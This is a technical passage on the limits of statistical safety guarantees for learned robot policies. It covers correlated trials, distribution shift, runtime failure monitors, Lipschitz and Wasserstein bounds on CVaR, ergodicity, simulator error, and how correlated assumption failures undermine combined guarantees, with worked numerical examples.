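All these bounds assume that the runs are independent, or at least exchangeable. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or are run back to back. Suppose 2,995 failure-free runs are collected in 30 sessions, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on how someone adjusted the camera that morning. The test then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent. Steps within a run are even more closely related, just as one long record of a robot that recovers slowly is worth few independent snapshots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates its failure detector on whole runs.

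The second assumption is that the robot will work under the test conditions. If the distribution of runs changes by a total variation distance d, the probability of failure can rise by as much as d. A change of 0.01, which few engineers would notice, could raise the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as reasons why conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment.

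If the size of the change is known, the bounds can allow for it. Majumdar and colleagues did this for larger obstacles than those in training, with a relative entropy of at most 0.082 between the two distributions. The guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent with 5,000 environments, although the estimated true rate was 91.8 percent. (A Lipschitz constant can also limit the effect of such a change.) For the warning system, Feldman and colleagues show that the miss rate is at most

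ε + (N/(N + 1)) (2d − d²)

where d is now the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states. With ε = 0.05, N = 25 and d = 0.1, the miss rate could reach 23 percent. In their simulation, the system kept working when one kind of collision became more common, provided that the data included some examples of it. When the data included none, the miss rate rose sharply.

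Changing the policy has a similar effect. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) states its failure bound for one fixed policy. If the engineer retrains the robot after 2,000 runs without a failure, those runs don't count towards a claim about the new policy. Even a safety improvement can invalidate a guarantee. Feldman and colleagues point out that a robot that always avoids the region flagged by their warning system will make its remaining errors where the system gives no alarm. They therefore keep the original policy running until an alarm occurs, then switch to a backup. Dixit and colleagues instead calibrate for the worst position in each room, so the guarantee does not depend on the robot's route.

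Simulation makes millions of runs practical, but it cannot reveal failures that the simulator leaves out. For example, a real robot using the navigation method VIA collided far more often than a simulated one. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) supports a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours with 265 billion random placement experiments, using recordings of human movement. The paper follows a safety standard that assumes a maximum speed for any part of the body, and it removes all test data above that speed, so the result does not cover people who move faster.

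### Fewer runs, more assumptions

According to Akella and colleagues, standards for products such as autonomous cars require failure rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, or even 1 in a billion. Because direct testing is expensive, they call for better test design and more use of what engineers already know about the system.

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery robot on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot fails to stop in 10 percent of these cases. It therefore fails this way on 1 trip in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary trips would probably include no such failure. If a pedestrian steps out in every one of 1,000 simulated trips, the engineer sees about 100 failures and multiplies the observed rate by 1/10,000. The correction requires knowing how often pedestrians step out.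 If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that do not involve a pedestrian.

Stress testing searches for the conditions in which a robot starts to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated trials near the conditions in which the robot succeeds half the time, and fits a model that predicts the chance of failure in any given condition. The method assumes that the engineer has listed the conditions that matter. To calculate an overall failure rate from these predictions, the engineer also has to know how often each condition occurs. *ROBOGATE* approves a policy only if it has no collisions in testing and meets other requirements, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. Zero collisions in 300 independent runs are still consistent with a collision rate of 1 percent.

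Monitoring the robot in use can catch failures that testing missed, if the alarm comes early enough and the robot has a safe way to respond. The monitor's guarantee depends on its calibration data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Feldman and colleagues limit missed failures, but their system needs at least 99 recorded failures to keep the miss rate at or below 1 percent. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs would need about 99,000 runs to produce them.

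Deployment also adds to the number of runs. A fleet of 100 robots that each make 30 trips a day would complete 3,000 trips daily and 3 million in less than three years. These trips could support a claim of 1 failure in a million only if the operator recorded every failure and left the policy unchanged throughout. The public would also be exposed to the robots before the evidence was complete.

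## Can the three properties support one another?

A test supports claims only about the conditions tested. A Lipschitz constant can extend those claims to slightly different conditions, and it can help show that a robot settles into the steady routine that long-run averages require. SafeMDP combined Lipschitz continuity with ergodicity by using a Lipschitz constant to certify states and then checking that the robot could return from them. Other combinations give bounds on risk, but these hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

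### Parcels heavier than the simulator expected

Suppose a delivery robot's cost per run rises by at most 2 for each extra kilogram it carries. The cost then has a Lipschitz constant L of 2 with respect to the parcel's weight. Engineers test the robot in a simulator, but real parcels have a slightly different distribution of weights. The Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions is the least average distance by which probability must move to turn one into the other. If W is 0.05 kilograms, it is possible to pair simulated parcels with real ones so that the weights in each pair differ by 50 grams on average. The costs then differ by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 on average, so

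|change in expected cost| ≤ L W

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove a similar result for CVaR. In terms of the tail fraction α, it implies

|change in CVaR_α| ≤ L W / α

The proof uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which divides the cost's average excess over a trial value z by α. For any z, the excess changes no faster than the cost, so its average changes by at most LW and the whole expression by at most LW/α. With α = 0.05, the CVaR can change by as much as 2, which is 20 times the limit for the average cost.

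The factor of 20 arises because a small average difference can come from a few large ones. Suppose every simulated run costs 1, and each extra kilogram adds exactly 2. Both of the changes below have a Wasserstein distance of 0.05:

| Real parcels | Average cost | 5 percent CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the simulator | 1 | 1 |
| All 50 grams heavier | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 20 is a kilogram heavier | 1.1 | 3 |

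Claims about tails therefore transfer less reliably from simulator to robot. A simulator can match 19 of 20 real runs and still be badly wrong about the other one. Measuring W on the real robot may not reveal this error, since 20 real deliveries have a 36 percent chance of including no heavy parcel.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that both limits are exact if the cost is convex and the conditions can take any value. In the worst case, a shrinking share of the probability moves an increasing distance. The same work covers mixtures of CVaRs, which Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots. A measure weighted equally between the average and the 5 percent CVaR can change by up to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20) × 0.1 = 1.05.

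A distance that penalises long moves more heavily can give a smaller upper limit on the change in CVaR. If W₂ is the root-mean-square distance and the cost is linear, the CVaR changes by at most LW₂/√α, which is 0.45 for W₂ = 0.05. But in the example with the few heavy parcels, W₂ is 0.22 and the limit is 2 again. The engineer gets a smaller limit only with evidence that rules out rare large errors.

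Wasserstein distance also covers outcomes that have zero probability in the model, whereas CVaR gives them no weight. If no simulated parcel weighs more than 5 kilograms, the distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the simulated one still include some with 6-kilogram parcels. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that risk measures give little information about which changes in the dynamics are plausible, and that a Wasserstein limit, which someone still has to choose, supplies this information.

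These results need a cost without jumps. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) relaxes the Lipschitz condition to

|J(a) − J(b)| ≤ L ‖a − b‖ˢ

with s between 0 and 1, which allows the cost to become infinitely steep at a point but still not to jump. The limit on the change in CVaR becomes LWˢ/α. For s = 0.5 and the same values as before, that is 8.9 instead of 2.

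Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, add the Wasserstein limit to a PAC-Bayes bound. In the earlier bound by Majumdar and colleagues, the allowance for changed conditions did not depend on the policy. Here it does, because each controller has its own Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost in the new conditions is at most

Ĉ + L W + √(2σ² (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1))

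where Ĉ is the average cost in n training runs and KL is the relative entropy between the trained distribution over controllers and the prior. Ĉ, L and σ² are averages over the trained distribution. The bound needs no cap on the cost, but it assumes that each controller's costs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

With σ = 1, KL = 3.9 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.18 for 1,000 runs and 0.02 for 100,000. LW stays at 0.1 regardless of the number of runs, so beyond some point making the controller less sensitive lowers the bound more than running further simulations. Herceg and Antunes show how to compute the bound for linear systems and give a numerical example. The bound applies to the expected cost, not the CVaR.

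### Loops that forget where they started

A Lipschitz constant can also show that a robot's long-run averages exist. Suppose two robots run the same policy and meet the same disturbances but start in different states. If the closed loop multiplies the distance between their states by at most κ per step on average, and κ is below 1, then after k steps the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their states is at most κᵏ times its initial value. All starting distributions therefore approach the same one, which is the loop's only stationary distribution. The factor may exceed 1 at some steps. If it is 1.2 on a random quarter of steps and 0.8 on the rest, the average is 0.9.

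Take the loop

x_next = 0.9x + noise

Two robots that start 1 metre apart are 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 metres apart after 50 steps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, each robot's position eventually varies around the target with a standard deviation of 0.23 metres, wherever it started. The unstabilised loop calculated earlier, with a factor of 1.24, could make a difference 47,000 times larger in 50 steps, and it has no stationary distribution when noise keeps disturbing it. The Lipschitz constant of the whole closed loop therefore has to be below 1 here, not just finite.

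If the cost of a step has a Lipschitz constant of 2 per metre, the expected cost at step 50 is within 0.01 of its long-run value, and the 5 percent CVaR is within 0.2 of its own. After 100 steps, even the CVaR is within about 0.001, so an engineer who discards the first 100 steps of a record introduces little error by treating the rest as typical.

Huang's thesis states conditions for geometric ergodicity, which means that the probability of every event approaches its long-run value at a geometric rate. It considers a quantity whose next value depends on its recent values plus noise, as a robot's position might under a fixed policy. A contraction factor below 1 is enough if the noise is independent from step to step, has a finite average size, and can take any value. Huang then weakens the condition, requiring contraction only outside some bounded region and allowing the dynamics to jump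 inside it.

This is encouraging for robots that make contact, but the theorem gives no settling time. Suppose that at each step, a robot at position x moves to 0.5x + 5 if x is positive and to 0.5x − 5 if x is negative, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Outside the range from −12.5 to 12.5, the loop contracts by a factor of at most 0.9, so the theorem applies. The robot has a single stationary distribution, divided equally between positions near 10 and positions near −10. At 50 steps per second, however, the robot would take more than 100 million years on average to cross between them.

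The assumption that noise can take any value is also stronger than it looks. Such noise can push the robot out of any state, so the assumption rules out absorbing states, such as damage from which the robot cannot recover.

### Simulator errors over a whole run

Contraction also limits how far a simulator's errors can build up. Suppose the simulator's next-state distribution is off by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.005 metres at every step. With κ = 0.9, each step shrinks the accumulated gap by a tenth and adds at most 0.005 metres, so the gap never exceeds 0.005/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05 metres. With L = 2 per metre, this again limits the change in expected cost per step to 0.1 and the change in the 5 percent CVaR of that cost to 2. With a factor of 1.24 instead of 0.9, the same error per step could grow to almost a kilometre in 50 steps.

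As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a limit of this kind for the expected total cost of a run:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γ L_C / (1 − γ)) × D

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the average Wasserstein error per step, and L_C bounds how fast the real robot's expected future cost changes with its state. If the cost of a single step has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the loop contracts by a factor of 0.9, then for γ = 0.99, L_C is at most 2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 18.3. An error of 0.005 per step then adds at most 9.1 to the total cost, or about 0.09 per step over an effective horizon of about 100 steps. For the loop with a factor of 1.24, this calculation gives no finite L_C.

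As and colleagues acknowledge that L_C and D are unknown without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses a substitute. It trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties and adds a penalty to the cost of any action for which the versions predict different next states. The paper proves that the policy is safe on the real robot if the mismatch is bounded and the penalty is large enough. But the penalty does not reflect errors that all the versions share. After training only in simulation, SPiDR met its cost limits on two real robots and clearly outperformed the methods it was compared with. These limits apply to expected cost, so they are Level I requirements.

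A robot can also estimate its real conditions after deployment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a safety condition for a policy that does this. The safety margin provided by cautious behaviour must be at least the cost's Lipschitz constant times the average error of the estimate. For a constant of 2 and an average error of 0.05, the margin must be at least 0.1. Because the condition uses the average error, an unusually bad estimate can still change the cost by more than the margin.

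### Risk without a final step

Once a robot's behaviour has settled, its stationary distribution can be used to define risk for a robot that runs indefinitely. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) minimises long-run CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of individual steps in steady operation. This differs from the CVaR of a whole run, which is calculated from the total cost of its steps.

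Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step it is stuck, and it is stuck 9.1 percent of the time. Its 10 percent long-run CVaR is 0.091/0.1 = 0.91, whether it gets stuck for 100 steps at a time or for 2, although the difference would matter to a hospital waiting for medicine. Wang and colleagues state this limitation and recommend the measure when the aim is to control how often high-penalty periods occur and how severe they are.

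The algorithm learns from one continuous run. For the worst 5 percent of costs, it keeps an estimate of the VaR. Whenever a cost exceeds the estimate, the algorithm raises the estimate by 0.95 of a small step, and otherwise lowers it by 0.05 of that step. The estimate stops drifting when 5 percent of costs exceed it. The algorithm also learns the value of each action and shifts the policy towards the best one. It does this gradually because every change of policy also changes the stationary distribution, and therefore the VaR.

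The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and a condition called uniform minorization. Roughly, this means two robots following the same policy always have some minimum chance of ending up in the same state, wherever they start. The condition fails if a robot can be permanently wrecked but some policy avoids wrecking it, because under that policy a working robot never ends up in the same state as a wrecked one. Even when the conditions hold, Wang and colleagues prove only that the policy converges to a locally best policy if it gets close enough to that policy late enough in training. They tested the algorithm on simulated machine replacement and energy storage, where it came closer to the best CVaR on average than an earlier algorithm by Rojas and Lee.

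Rojas and Lee argue that classical risk theory does not fit an agent that never stops learning. They require the agent to assess its risk from a finite record and to keep revising that assessment. Static measures do not meet this requirement, because a measure over an endless run would need infinite memory, while one that stops at step N ignores everything that happens later. They also reject nested measures because these are time consistent, which in their view prevents later observations from changing which of two outcomes the agent considers riskier.

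The objection to static risk is fair, but the one to nested risk seems too strong. Time consistency requires that if an agent is certain to judge one option no riskier than another at the next step, it also judges it no riskier now. The ranking can still change when the agent learns something unexpected. Expected cost is a nested measure, and a robot that minimises it can still change its route when it finds a road closed. A more practical difficulty is that nested risk depends on a model of all future steps, so the robot has to recalculate it whenever the dynamics change.

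Rojas and Lee define an ergodic risk measure as one that the agent can calculate accurately from a recent stretch of observations and that does not enforce time consistency. Long-run CVaR meets this definition under their assumptions. To evaluate a fixed policy, they assume the unichain condition, so that the agent always ends up in the same group of states. To choose between policies, they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The environment may change during the agent's life, but these conditions must hold in each version of it.

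So far, Rojas and Lee have tested the idea only on two toy tasks in which an agent chooses between two "worlds" with different rewards. In one task, they made the agent gradually more risk-averse, and it correctly moved to the world with the better tail. In the other, the rewards changed over time and the agent kept finding the world with the higher CVaR. Neither task contains a state the agent cannot leave.

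### A certificate for misread sensors

A guarantee can also combine smoothness and risk directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum for a policy's performance when an attacker alters its observations. The paper measures performance by entropic risk applied to rewards, where a more negative parameter β makes the evaluation more cautious. The attacker has a total budget ε for the whole run and does not directly change the robot's true state or dynamics.

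The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. This makes a small alteration hard to notice. If the attacker shifts an observation by ε, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this is 0.20. Because the limit grows by at most 0.4/σ per unit of ε, the noise gives the policy's behaviour a kind of Lipschitz constant even if the underlying network jumps between actions. Li and colleagues then compute the worst performance over all distributions of runs within this distance. They estimate it from simulated runs, with 99 percent confidence.

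A distance of 0.20 is still large for rare failures, because it would allow the probability of a crash to rise from 0.1 percent to about 20 percent. Li and colleagues use a tighter comparison when the budget limits the Euclidean size of the alterations. They also assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, reasoning that its effects carry through the rest of the run. The budgets they tested on a simulated lunar lander, from 0 to 1, are small for a persistent fault. A sensor that is wrong by 0.05 at each of 500 steps has a combined Euclidean error of 1.1.

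In the lander, cart-pole and machine replacement tasks, policies trained to avoid risk generally had better certificates than those trained to maximise average reward, even when the certificate covered only the average reward. On the lander, the certificates improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 but got worse at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the machine task, where a moderately cautious policy services the machine early, so a slightly wrong reading of its wear rarely changes the decision, while an excessively cautious policy spends too much on maintenance.

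### One fall

Suppose a legged robot trots towards a kerb like those it has cleared in every test. This time its toe is a fraction of a millimetre too low, so it trips and lands on its back.

Contact makes the dynamics jump, so the Lipschitz assumption fails first. If the cost function assigns 1 to a clean crossing and 100 to a fall, raising the kerb by 0.1 millimetres can change the cost by 99. The Lipschitz constant L is then at least 990,000 per metre. If real kerbs differ from simulated ones by an average of 0.1 millimetres, LW is at least 99, which is the entire range of the cost.

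If the robot cannot stand up, it is also in an absorbing state, and neither long-run CVaR nor the long-run average can distinguish between policies that all eventually fall. A reliable way of getting up would remove the absorbing state but not the jump. Judging by Huang's weaker condition, long-run averages could then exist despite the jump, but a fall that breaks a leg would still be permanent.

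The fall is also missing from the test data, and so from any CVaR that engineers calculated from them. Simulation is least dependable during a fall, too. In work by As and colleagues, the disagreement between simulated versions of a four-legged robot rises sharply when it stumbles or flips over.

An engineer who treats these as separate safeguards may therefore greatly overestimate their combined strength. Suppose 1 percent of sites have kerbs that can trip the robot. At those sites, each of the three assumptions fails with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and elsewhere none fails. Each assumption then fails at 0.9 percent of all sites. Multiplying these three rates gives a joint failure rate of less than 1 site in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.73 percent of sites, 10,000 times as high.

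The engineer can add the three failure probabilities even if the assumptions depend on one another, so at least one assumption fails at no more than 2.7 percent of sites. To claim that the probability of all three failing together is lower than the 0.9 percent for any one of them, the engineer would need evidence about how often they fail at the same kerb.
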